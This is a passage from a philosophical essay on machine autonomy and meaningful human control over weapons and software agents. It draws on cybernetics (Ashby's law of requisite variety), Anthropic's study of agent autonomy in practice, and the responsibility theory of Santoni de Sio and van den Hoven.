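The middle claim is that how autonomous a machine is depends on its deployment and the organisation around it, as well as on the machine itself. What a machine does without people depends partly on its abilities and partly on the task, surroundings and limits that people give it. Because people can change those conditions without changing the machine, the same machine can be more autonomous in one deployment than in another. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took roughly this position in 2012 when it opposed fixed levels of autonomy, and the historian of technology David Mindell calls the idea "situated autonomy".

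In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen examines what autonomy means for weapons. He starts from a demanding definition by the engineer David Kaber, under which an autonomous agent must be viable (able to keep functioning in its environment), independent of other agents' help, and self-governing (free to set goals and form a strategy). Kaber does not recognise degrees of autonomy. A ship's close-in gun survives at sea and can fire without help, but under his definition it is only automated because it does not set its own goals.

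Schraagen relaxes these requirements by analogy with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people cannot reason perfectly about complicated problems but reason sensibly within a simplified picture of them. Schraagen argues that a weapon likewise behaves autonomously only within a simplified model of the world, and that people set most of its bounds. He calls the ability to select and engage targets "platform autonomy". "Mission autonomy" concerns what the system should do and within which constraints, which is for people to decide, often hundreds of them over months of planning, design and testing. Schraagen compares a rule that considers only what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation made likely.

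The distinction is useful, but the label "mission autonomy" is confusing. Schraagen first assigns it to people and then describes it as something weapons have in varying degrees, so that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it) has more of it than a guided missile. It would be clearer to say that people have given the munition a wider mission.

Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also give the agent powers and resources that increase it. For example, if an army gives a drone better maps and a place to recharge, the drone depends less on its pilot to navigate and recharge.

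Defenders of the property view could reply that deployment changes how much of its autonomy a machine uses, but not how much it has, just as a speed limiter restricts a car's speed without changing its engine. It would be easier to judge this reply with records of what many people, using the same machine in different ways, let it do. Such records now exist for software agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

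### Software agents: the user's role

Some researchers still define an agent's autonomy as a capacity. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance and list it among five dimensions on which agents differ. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after what is left for the user to do:

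1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only clears obstacles, for instance by supplying a password or signing off a risky step.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

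Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across these levels to show that the levels are a choice. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level one, the user searches and reads, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level three, the agent drafts a research plan, asks which areas to explore further and changes course when the user comments. At level five, it finds the data, writes the analysis and delivers a finished report. A less capable agent can also have more autonomy, as when an agent that can use only a calculator runs unsupervised all day while a far more capable one stops for advice.

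This illustrates the middle thesis but isn't evidence for it, because nobody built and compared the five versions. Feng and colleagues do propose a test, in which an evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and rates it at level five if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds the kind of help an approver would give, then a consultant's, and so on until the agent succeeds. But this partly measures capability again, because an incompetent agent designed to work entirely alone would fail the first round and receive a lower level.

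Their definition also allows the user to be another AI agent. A program can therefore be at level one, where it does only what its user directs, without any person being involved. In Castelfranchi's terms, it depends on its user and is autonomous from every human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to decide how strictly an organisation should govern its agents. It describes the scale as one of autonomy from a human user, which is the version a regulator would need.

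Formally defining a role also does not guarantee that anyone performs it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

### Software agents: autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what users actually do. It drew on whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on a sample of 998,481 single actions, such as running a piece of code, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

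Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability alone were responsible. It also concedes that users, tasks and the product were all changing at the time. The trend is therefore only weak evidence about what made the agent more autonomous.

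Differences between users are more informative. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Perhaps experience builds trust, or perhaps the people who stay for 750 sessions were more trusting to begin with. For the middle thesis it hardly matters, because on either explanation much the same software gets more freedom from some users than from others. (Anthropic did not hold the model version or the difficulty of the tasks fixed, so this is not a controlled comparison.)

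The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. This is hard to describe on a single scale, because the agent seems both more and less autonomous with experienced users. It is easier with a separate z for each kind of decision, because these users gave up control over individual steps but kept control over the direction of the work, moving from being in the loop to being on the loop.

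The agent's own behaviour mattered too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its questions outnumbered users' interruptions. Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not see checks that customers made later, outside the records. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to test for correctness.

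Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that the model, the user and the product produce it together. But it also reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. This implies two separate quantities, what a model could do alone and what it does alone. The study gives fairly good evidence that the second varies with the user, but someone who considers autonomy a property of the machine can still reserve the word for the first. Which quantity is called autonomy matters little, as long as a regulator who wants to know about both measures each separately.

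### The strong thesis: no autonomy outside the arrangement

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, is the best-known defender of the strong claim that autonomy exists only within arrangements of people and machines, and that neither has it independently. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (Suchman, 2006) proposed that scholars should argue less about whether machines are like people and study how people in practice come to treat the two as similar or different. *Human–machine autonomies* (Weber and Suchman, 2016) traces how early cybernetics challenged the idea of the self-contained agent yet kept parts of it, then applies this approach to weapons. It describes agency as "an effect of particular human-machine configurations" and not an attribute of either side (quoted in Huelss, *Norms are what machines make of them*). The title of a later conversation, *There is no such thing as a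 machine that acts outside of...* (Suchman and Thimm, 2024), which ends with "relations with humans", states the claim more bluntly.

The argument is roughly that nothing acts without the people and things that make its action possible. The drone needs maps, a target profile and an order, and the pilot needs the drone, its camera and a screen. Procedures, controls and laws, rather than nature, determine where one party's contribution ends and the other's begins. The same shot at the same vehicle is the pilot's decision if the pilot has an approval button, and the drone's if there is no button. On this view, acting autonomously means making a contribution of one's own, so whether anyone or anything acts autonomously depends on the arrangement that separates the contributions.

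Huelss argues that even fairly simple surveillance drones give their operators an already processed picture of what is happening on the ground, which shapes what they regard as normal or suspicious. When an operator approves a strike based on that picture, the system has already partly shaped the operator's judgement.

The first premise is true, but it is equally true of a hammer, and nobody would dispute the strong thesis if it meant only that people make machines and give them purposes. The thesis depends mainly on the second premise, which is only partly right. Procedures settle whose decision a shot is, but not everything about what the drone can do. If the whole crew died after launch, a drone without the approval step could still attack the next radar vehicle it found, whereas a drone without recognition software could not, whatever the procedures.

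Pianca and Santucci reach a related conclusion with a different argument. They object to defining a robot's autonomy as independence, because this does not explain how the robot comes to act well without supervision. In a home or a hospital, it must first learn skills and social norms, many of which nobody could write down in advance, and it learns them from people. Its autonomy grows out of interdependence, and independence comes later, if at all. This is a good account of how a social robot might acquire autonomy, but it does not follow that the robot still needs those people whenever it uses what it has learned. Pianca and Santucci also accept that robots on the seabed or on Mars have few such relationships.

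Weber and Suchman have a political purpose as well as a theoretical one. They want to strengthen the case against automating weapons, and they object to treating automation as inevitable when people are bringing it about and could stop. They ask readers to accept that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern war and also to mark out human responsibility. These requests are compatible if people draw the line between human and machine, because they can then draw it deliberately, much as the law holds a company's directors responsible for work that hundreds of employees did. Deciding where to draw it requires a separate theory of responsibility, which the strong thesis does not provide.

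### Capability, soldiers and denial

Critics may object that talk of relations hides real differences in capability. Better paperwork will not give a drone the ability to tell a radar vehicle from a school bus. The weak and middle theses are compatible with this point, since the machine remains one of the terms of the relation and its abilities limit how much freedom any organisation can usefully give it. The strong thesis is harder to reconcile with it. Huelss argues that technical sophistication does not determine how weapons affect norms about force, and this may well be right, because crude systems also change what soldiers see as normal. But an inspector who has to decide whether a weapon will hit the wrong vehicle still needs to know how good its software is.

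Another objection is that the relational view fits soldiers as well as it fits machines. The Defense Science Board accepted the comparison, remarking that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is. A soldier also works within orders, depends on supplies and sees the battlefield partly through instruments. If the relational view stopped there, it would leave out the difference between soldiers and machines that matters most to people who oppose autonomous weapons.

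Castelfranchi's theory can capture some of the difference between a soldier's autonomy and a drone's. In Omicini's summary, a fully socially autonomous agent has its own goals and adopts other people's only by choice, as a way of achieving some of its own. Others can change its goals only by trying to change its beliefs, and it has its own standards for what to believe. A soldier roughly fits this description and can refuse an order, whereas an engineer can replace a drone's target profile without persuading it of anything. The relational form of autonomy therefore applies to both, but in very different ways. Neither it nor the engineers' scales show that the soldier is morally responsible and the drone is not.

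The most practically important objection to the relational view is that it lets makers and governments deny that any weapon is autonomous. *Crossing the line*, a blog post, reproduces the opening of Weber and Suchman's essay alongside a *New York Times* report on an American anti-ship missile. In a test off California, pilots at first directed the missile, but halfway to its destination it cut communication with them. It then selected one of three ships without human oversight and struck it. The Pentagon called the missile only semiautonomous, arguing that people were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions.

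Schraagen notes that people program the target parameters of loitering munitions, just as they do for guided missiles. This leads him to the "uneasy conclusion" that loitering munitions are under human control and not autonomous. He avoids this conclusion by calling all current weapons boundedly autonomous, with no sharp divisions among them.

Both denials depend on changing y and z without saying so. The missile depended on its programmers for the class of target, but once it had cut the link, it was autonomous from everybody in choosing which of the three ships to hit. When y and z are specified, these claims are compatible, and the first is no reason to withhold the second. The weak thesis therefore makes this kind of denial harder, but careless use of the middle thesis makes it easier, because a manufacturer can always point to the orders, the testing and the target lists and truthfully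 say that people have bounded the weapon's autonomy. A treaty that relied on "bounded autonomy" would have no threshold, so it would need to specify whose absence counts and for which decisions, as the ICRC's definition does.

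## Autonomy in systems theory

On the relational view, anyone who calls a drone autonomous should specify whom it is autonomous from and in what respect. Specifying this does not establish how much a pilot's veto or a commander's time limit affects where a missile lands. Systems theory, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them produces alone, offers ways to analyse that effect and sometimes to calculate it. But systems theorists define autonomy differently. Control engineers look at what a system can achieve despite disturbances, some biologists ask whether it produces itself, and researchers on "joint cognitive systems" treat people and machines as one unit.

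### Feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the effects of its actions and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide such a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop fails if any of these fails. For example, a drone pilot whose video feed has frozen is not controlling the drone's attacks, even if the veto button still works.

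A thermostat can correct an error only after it has occurred. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contrasts this regulation by error with regulation by cause, which responds to the cause of a disturbance. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body generate more heat. When icy air blows past, nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and the body starts generating heat before the blood cools. Regulation by error can only partly succeed, whereas regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. An autopilot can correct a two-degree drift off course, but nobody can correct a strike on the wrong vehicle, so whoever controls the strike needs the relevant information beforehand.

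### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a game played on a table of outcomes to analyze how much regulation a controller can achieve. One player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other player, the controller, sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where the row and column meet contains the outcome.

If no outcome appears twice in the same column, the second player has to switch columns to get the same outcome in two different rows. With four columns, one outcome can cover at most four rows, so 16 rows produce at least four outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

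For example, gusts might leave a hovering drone facing any of 16 compass points, while its controller can turn it only by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For any given turn, the 16 starting headings lead to 16 different final headings, so the condition holds. The controller can at best bring the drone into one quarter of the compass, which leaves four possible headings. To make it face north every time, the controller would need 16 different turns.

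Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty written as H:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

If the 16 starting headings are equally likely, their entropy is 4 bits, while four equally likely turns have an entropy of 2 bits. The outcome therefore has at least 2 bits of uncertainty, as much as four equally likely outcomes would have. In terms of entropy, the condition on columns is that, for a known response, the outcomes must be at least as uncertain as the disturbances.

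The law of requisite variety is a theorem about tables and, as Ashby put it, "owes nothing to experiment", so no invention can get round it. It does not determine how many kinds of situation a drone will meet or which outcomes are acceptable. For example, if the crew only need the camera to cover the northern quarter, four turns are enough.

A controller with too few responses can acquire more, or somebody can remove some of the disturbances. Engineers remove disturbances by putting a train on rails, and a commander does so by sending a drone only to a valley without civilians. If this reduces 16 kinds of situation to four, four responses may be enough to produce a single outcome. This gives some support to Wood's view that people can control a weapon through limits set beforehand, provided the limits keep working. If refugees walk into the valley, the disturbances return and the drone has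 no new responses to them.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to the oversight of software agents. It argues that a single audit cannot be the only check on a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof. The argument is weaker against a limit that stays in force, such as a software block on flying outside the valley.

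### An operator who can only approve or veto

The pilot of the radar-hunting drone can approve a strike or refuse it. Suppose that refusing ends the attack, and that 16 kinds of situation can arise when the drone proposes a target. In four of them, the drone should strike at once, and in another four it should not strike. In four more, it should wait until some civilians have passed. In the last four, the real radar vehicle is parked next to the one the drone proposed.

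A pilot who vetoes everything reduces the outcomes to one, because a veto leads to no strike in all 16 situations. Dividing 16 situations by two responses would give a minimum of eight outcomes, but that calculation requires each response to produce a different outcome in every situation. Ashby extended the law to cover cases where this condition fails. If an outcome can occur up to k times under one response, we subtract log k from the minimum. Here k is 16, so the minimum is 4 − 4 − 1, or minus one bit, which rules nothing out.

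A well-informed pilot could use a veto to prevent every wrongful strike, so the law does not show that a veto is too weak to do this. But the pilot can get the best result in only eight of the 16 situations, because there is no button for waiting or for choosing the other vehicle. In the other eight, the pilot must give up a legitimate strike to avoid a wrongful one. An army that badly wants the legitimate targets may press its pilots to approve, so a "wait" button could protect civilians better than another warning against hasty approval.

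The pilot also needs information to veto only the wrongful strikes, though not to veto every strike. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could without it. If the screen shows the same picture of a vehicle in all 16 situations, the pilot's choice cannot depend on the situation.

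Lack of time has a similar effect. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do), and hold that effective variety must match the disturbances. The C-RAM operator with half a second to override a gun has two possible responses, but usually has time for only one.

### Control through a capable machine

Ashby's scheme also explains how a machine's autonomy can increase a person's control. He adds a controller who chooses the regulator's target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets the chosen outcome whatever the disturbances. A captain whose autopilot can make all 16 turns on its own can have any of the 16 headings. If the autopilot can make only four, the captain can at best count on a heading in the correct quarter of the compass.

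A captain can rely on a machine to steer only if the captain sets its goal and the goal expresses what the captain wants. A heading is easy to specify, but "enemy radar vehicles, unless civilians are near" is much harder. If the description is wrong, a more capable drone produces a result further from what its commander intended.

Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same situation, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one more often and the other less, so it is not the best possible regulator. In the best regulators, all the responses to a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them. This leaves a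 rule that assigns one response to each situation, which Conant and Ashby count as a model.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A pilot who vetoes every strike also follows such a rule and produces outcomes with zero entropy, but need not know anything about the valley. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment to judge the effects of its interventions. The claim is sensible wherever different situations require different responses, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem's measure of success also does not depend on what the outcomes are, so a weapon that hit a hospital on every mission would also produce outcomes with zero entropy.

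### A control engineer's measure of autonomy

*Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines autonomy relative to a particular set of goals and uncertainties. To be autonomous, a system must be able to achieve all of those goals under all of those uncertainties without outside help. This is similar to Castelfranchi's definition, which specifies whom a machine depends on and for what, but Antsaklis adds the conditions under which the machine can operate without that help. An airport train and a city car both carry passengers between two points, but the car needs more autonomy because it has to cope with pedestrians, other drivers and bad weather.

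Antsaklis calculates a system's level of autonomy by multiplying a measure of its goals by a measure of the uncertainties it can handle. He assumes that the intervention a system needs is the inverse of the uncertainty it can handle, so the level of autonomy equals goals divided by interventions. A thermostat that detects whether anyone is at home needs fewer adjustments by the residents than a simple one to achieve the same comfort, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

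The comparison works well when two systems have the same goals, but if their goals differ, somebody has to decide how much each goal is worth. A train that scored six for goals and two for uncertainties would tie with a drone that scored two and six, but a buyer or regulator would learn very little from the tie. The inverse relation is also doubtful, because a wind-up toy needs no intervention to cross a table yet can cope with almost no uncertainty.

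### Systems that produce themselves

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a far more demanding account of autonomy. They argued that living things are distinguished by autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes its own proteins and membrane, which in turn sustain the chemical processes that make them. According to *Tutorial*, an online guide to the theory, Maturana and Varela counted anything that does this in physical space as a living system.

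In this tradition, autonomy means organisational closure. The processes that maintain a system depend on one another in a closed circle, even though matter and energy pass through the system. Such circles can combine to form a new unit, as when algae and fungi maintain each other as a lichen (Varela, *The Creative Circle*). If the circle breaks, the unit disappears. Varela (1997) adds that closure gives an organism a point of view from which things matter to it, as sugar matters to a bacterium, and concludes that "organisms are autonomous, not heteronomously directed".

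A drone has no closure of this kind. Factories make its airframe and sensors, engineers write or train its software, and the drone replaces none of these itself. Needing electricity does not disqualify it, since animals need food. But a drone that recharged itself, or even rewrote some of its own code, would still not qualify if people had to produce the rest of it. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) call man-made systems "allo-referring" because designers give their inputs and outputs a purpose within some larger system.

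On this theory, living systems are hard to control from outside. Maturana imagines a pilot who lands in complete darkness by keeping the instrument readings within certain limits. The pilot's friends admire a perfect landing, but the pilot only managed the readings. Living systems likewise only keep their own states steady, and it is observers who describe them as having inputs and outputs. An outsider can disturb such a system, but its own organisation determines how it changes.

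Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who take a similar view of politics and call control a collapsing fantasy. Watson and Brezovec want people to observe how a system works and shape its conditions instead of commanding it. Chin and colleagues reply that doing this successfully is a form of control. A delivery company, for example, gets parcels delivered by setting routes and bonuses, without steering its drivers' trucks. This reply seems right, and it applies to armies too.

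Researchers disagree about whether this tradition is compatible with cybernetics. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, consider it "radically incompatible" with Ashby's approach, whereas *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes living things as control systems that must match the complexity of their environment. Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, suggests treating control as a connection between systems, without deciding in advance which variables are inputs and which are outputs. None of this helps to classify weapons. No existing weapon has the organisational closure that a bacterium has, so a treaty that used closure as its threshold would cover none of them.

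### The person and the machine as one controller

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complicated technology, developed the idea of a joint cognitive system. They treat a person and a machine as a single unit that exercises control. For example, they study the pilot and the autopilot together, rather than separately, and ask whether the two can keep a flight on course, notice when something is going wrong, and recover. On this view, the pair as a whole has or loses control, and the same is true of autonomy, as far as the word applies at all.

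Antsaklis gives an example that fits this approach. A car and its driver together can hold a lane and a steady speed through wind and hills. The car's control systems alone may need help to do the same, so they are less autonomous by this measure, and the most autonomous system on the road may be one that includes a human driver.

Joint control can work well even when it leaves people little to decide. Before the Second World War, the US Army asked the Sperry company for an anti-aircraft system with minimal human intervention. According to *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014), which draws on Mindell's history, Sperry's T-6 needed nine operators, each handling one variable in the calculation. The engineers called them "manual servomechanisms". They made the system more accurate because even unskilled people could remove errors from corrupted data by eye. Although all nine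 were in the loop, their task was to pass on a value and did not include judging the target.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, also study people and machines as a single larger system. They argue that intelligent machines cannot share an understanding of a situation with people, partly because the machines lack requisite variety and cannot reason about counterfactuals. But current language models routinely answer counterfactual questions. And requisite variety is a relation between a controller, a goal and a set of disturbances, so a machine can lack it only for a particular goal and set of disturbances. For example, a drone may have enough for a gusty runway but too little for a crowded market.

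### Three verdicts on one drone

Suppose the army removes the pilot's approval step, so that the drone can fire even when the enemy jams its radio. The three traditions give different verdicts on the change:

| Tradition | What autonomy is | What control is | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | Achieving goals despite uncertainty, without intervention | Keeping outcomes within a target range | The drone becomes more autonomous |
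| Self-production | Organisational closure | Maintaining one's own organisation | None: the drone still has no autonomy |
| Joint cognitive systems | An ability of people and machines together | Keeping the joint activity on course | The whole may gain or lose |

The last verdict depends on whether jamming or false matches cause more failures. Removing the approval step helps the drone and its crew cope with jamming, but the pilot no longer has a chance to notice that a target matching the stored profile is a school bus. Each verdict follows from its own definition of autonomy, so appealing to "systems theory" does not settle whether a weapon is autonomous.

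### Who draws the boundary

A cell makes its own membrane, which largely determines where the cell ends. A drone and its crew have no membrane, so an analyst has to choose the system boundary. If the system is only the drone, the pilot's approval counts as outside intervention and lowers the system's score on Antsaklis's measure of autonomy. If the system includes the pilot, the approval is internal and the score is higher, even though the drone and pilot behave in the same way. A defence ministry that includes the pilot could therefore say that the system contains human control, while critics who count only the drone could say that it doesn't.

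The choice of boundary is partly constrained. Ashby treats a first boundary as provisional and moves it if some unexplained disturbance gets in. Antsaklis makes the boundary depend partly on the goals. Hollnagel and Woods include something that matters for control if the joint system can control it, and leave it out otherwise. Anyone can test a proposed boundary by looking for something outside it that changes the result.

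A boundary that works well for prediction may be wrong for assigning responsibility. Only the manufacturer can update the drone's target profile, and the crew cannot control the manufacturer. By Hollnagel and Woods's rule, the company is part of the crew's environment, like the weather. But if a faulty profile leads the drone to strike an ambulance, people will rightly want the company to answer for it. Umbrello's use of systems theory includes designers and planners for similar reasons, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents includes managers and regulators. Weber and Suchman openly widen the unit of analysis for their political purpose. The wider boundary is often better, but the reasons for preferring it come from ethics and law.

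### Effective control and morally sufficient control

Ashby assumed throughout that someone else had already chosen the goal. Chin and colleagues include the choice in their definition of control. Under this definition, someone is in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway and can reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues also require specifying who is in control and at what level. This is an improvement, because a pilot may control an aircraft without controlling the campaign. But a commander who sets out to destroy a village and reliably does so also satisfies the definition.

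Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) build a cybernetic model of meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, but they still have to separate "meaningful" from "effective". They do not consider a drug dealer's control of an attack dog meaningful, though it may be very effective, and they contrast it with an officer's control of a well-trained police dog. The commands, the training and the dog's obedience could be the same in both cases, so we could not distinguish them from a description of the control loop.

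Systems theory is more useful for showing that control is missing. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, bringing a legal condition into a control loop requires somebody to make it measurable, sense it, connect it to a decision rule and tie that rule to an intervention. If neither the drone nor the pilot can detect civilians, nobody is controlling the risk to them during the flight, whatever the rules of engagement require. But a loop that meets all these requirements can still enforce a rule that permits far too many deaths, and calculating variety will not reveal that problem.

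## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to human reasons

Cybernetics can show whether a drone's pilot and commander reliably get the outcomes they aim for, but not whether their control makes them morally responsible for those outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and extended it to actions that people carry out through machines.

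### Why presence and influence are not enough

A person in the loop can affect part of what happens but not the morally more important parts. The pilot of the radar-hunting drone can refuse a target but cannot change the stored profile that determines which vehicles the drone proposes. A person in the loop may also lack information or options.

A person can intentionally contribute to an outcome without having meaningful control over it. Somebody who deliberately presses a fire button lacks meaningful control over the strike if they are psychologically unable to respond properly in that situation, or if they misunderstand what the weapon can do. The law makes a similar distinction. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for harm that it merely caused, but a criminal conviction usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government names an officer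 to answer for an autonomous weapon without making sure that the officer meets these conditions, punishing the officer would be unfair, and prosecutors might well fail to get a conviction.

### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes. Some think that responsibility requires a special power to escape causal influences. Sceptics reply that nobody has this power, so nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided they have rational control over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism partly because people may be able to keep rational control, and therefore responsibility, while acting through a machine. If responsibility required a special human power, it might disappear just because someone handed a decision to a machine.

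This account starts from Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control, which Battaglia used to contrast people with machines. A person has guidance control over an action when the process behind it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia may recognise a reason to go outside, because somebody in the street needs help and helping would be safe, but still be unable to act on it. Addiction, brain injury and threats can also stop people from responding to reasons.

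People make the process behind their decisions their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond very well to reasons, but the process is not the victim's own.

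Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then include machines in the process, citing philosophers who hold that a person's thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If they are right, a drone can be part of the process by which a commander decides and acts, and we can ask whether the commander, crew, procedures and drone together respond to reasons. This step requires only that people act through drones, so one can accept it without believing that a drone is literally part of anyone's mind.

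### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define responsiveness for such a mixed system with a test borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts this year's Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows last year's, in which Federer beat Nadal. A tennis fan switches on the television, takes the match to be this year's and concludes that Federer is the champion. Federer later wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so Nozick says the fan does not know who won. He holds that knowledge must track the facts, meaning that the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false.

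A commander might use a sensor system to find out whether children are near a target. The sensor system tracks this fact if it would report children if and only if they were there. The system as a whole must also track the relevant moral reasons. If children are present, the commander has a strong reason to call off the attack, and the system must respond by not attacking.

The full tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the relevant facts about its environment. This holds however many devices, models and layers of organisation lie between people and the final effects. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean that an army would need evidence that its drone responds in this way. A good record so far might not be enough, as a simple image classifier shows.

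The classifier, an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, learns to distinguish wolves from huskies. In their telling, it does so without error on new photographs. But most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it has learned only to look for snow:

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
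| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |

The classifier tracks wolves only if it answers "wolf" when it sees one and, in a wide variety of settings, would answer "wolf" for a wolf but not for another animal. It gives the right answer for the wolf in snow, but its answers for the other wolf and the husky in snow show that it would go wrong in other settings.

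Ordinary accuracy tests can miss that a system is responding to the wrong features. Suppose that 95 of 100 wolf photographs contain snow and 95 of 100 husky photographs do not. A program that detects only snow gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. If park rangers use it in summer, when there is no snow, it misses every wolf. A drone could have the same fault if all the radar vehicles in its training images were parked on dirt tracks. It might do well in desert trials and later propose a school bus on a dirt track as a target. To find out whether the drone is responding to the vehicle or the background, testers have to move the same vehicle to different backgrounds and put different vehicles on the same background.

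### The tracing condition

The requirement that the process be the person's own becomes the tracing condition. People can be responsible for something they could not control at the time if they were responsible for getting into that position. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely, but is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace the crash to whoever drugged it instead.

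With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to any of several people. An airline pilot may have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots should check in advance, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a collision even if they can no longer prevent it. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility sometimes traces back to one of them. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

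The full tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately praise or blame them for how the system affects the world, given their role.

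At least one person must both understand what the system can do and feel responsible for its use. Suppose the programmers know that their drone confuses buses with radar vehicles, but think that only the commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, believe that the drone can tell the two apart. Nobody intends any harm, but there is a responsibility gap because the people who feel responsible don't know about the danger.

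The tracing condition is hard for an army to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to know before deploying an autonomous drone: how accurate and destructive it is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its human monitors are trained. A regulation can make the general answerable for all this even if the general is unable to judge it, so tracing requires training as well as rules. Tracing is partly meant to prevent harm, because someone who understands the danger and feels responsible for it is more likely to act before anyone is hurt.

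### Bad aims, other people's reasons and greater autonomy

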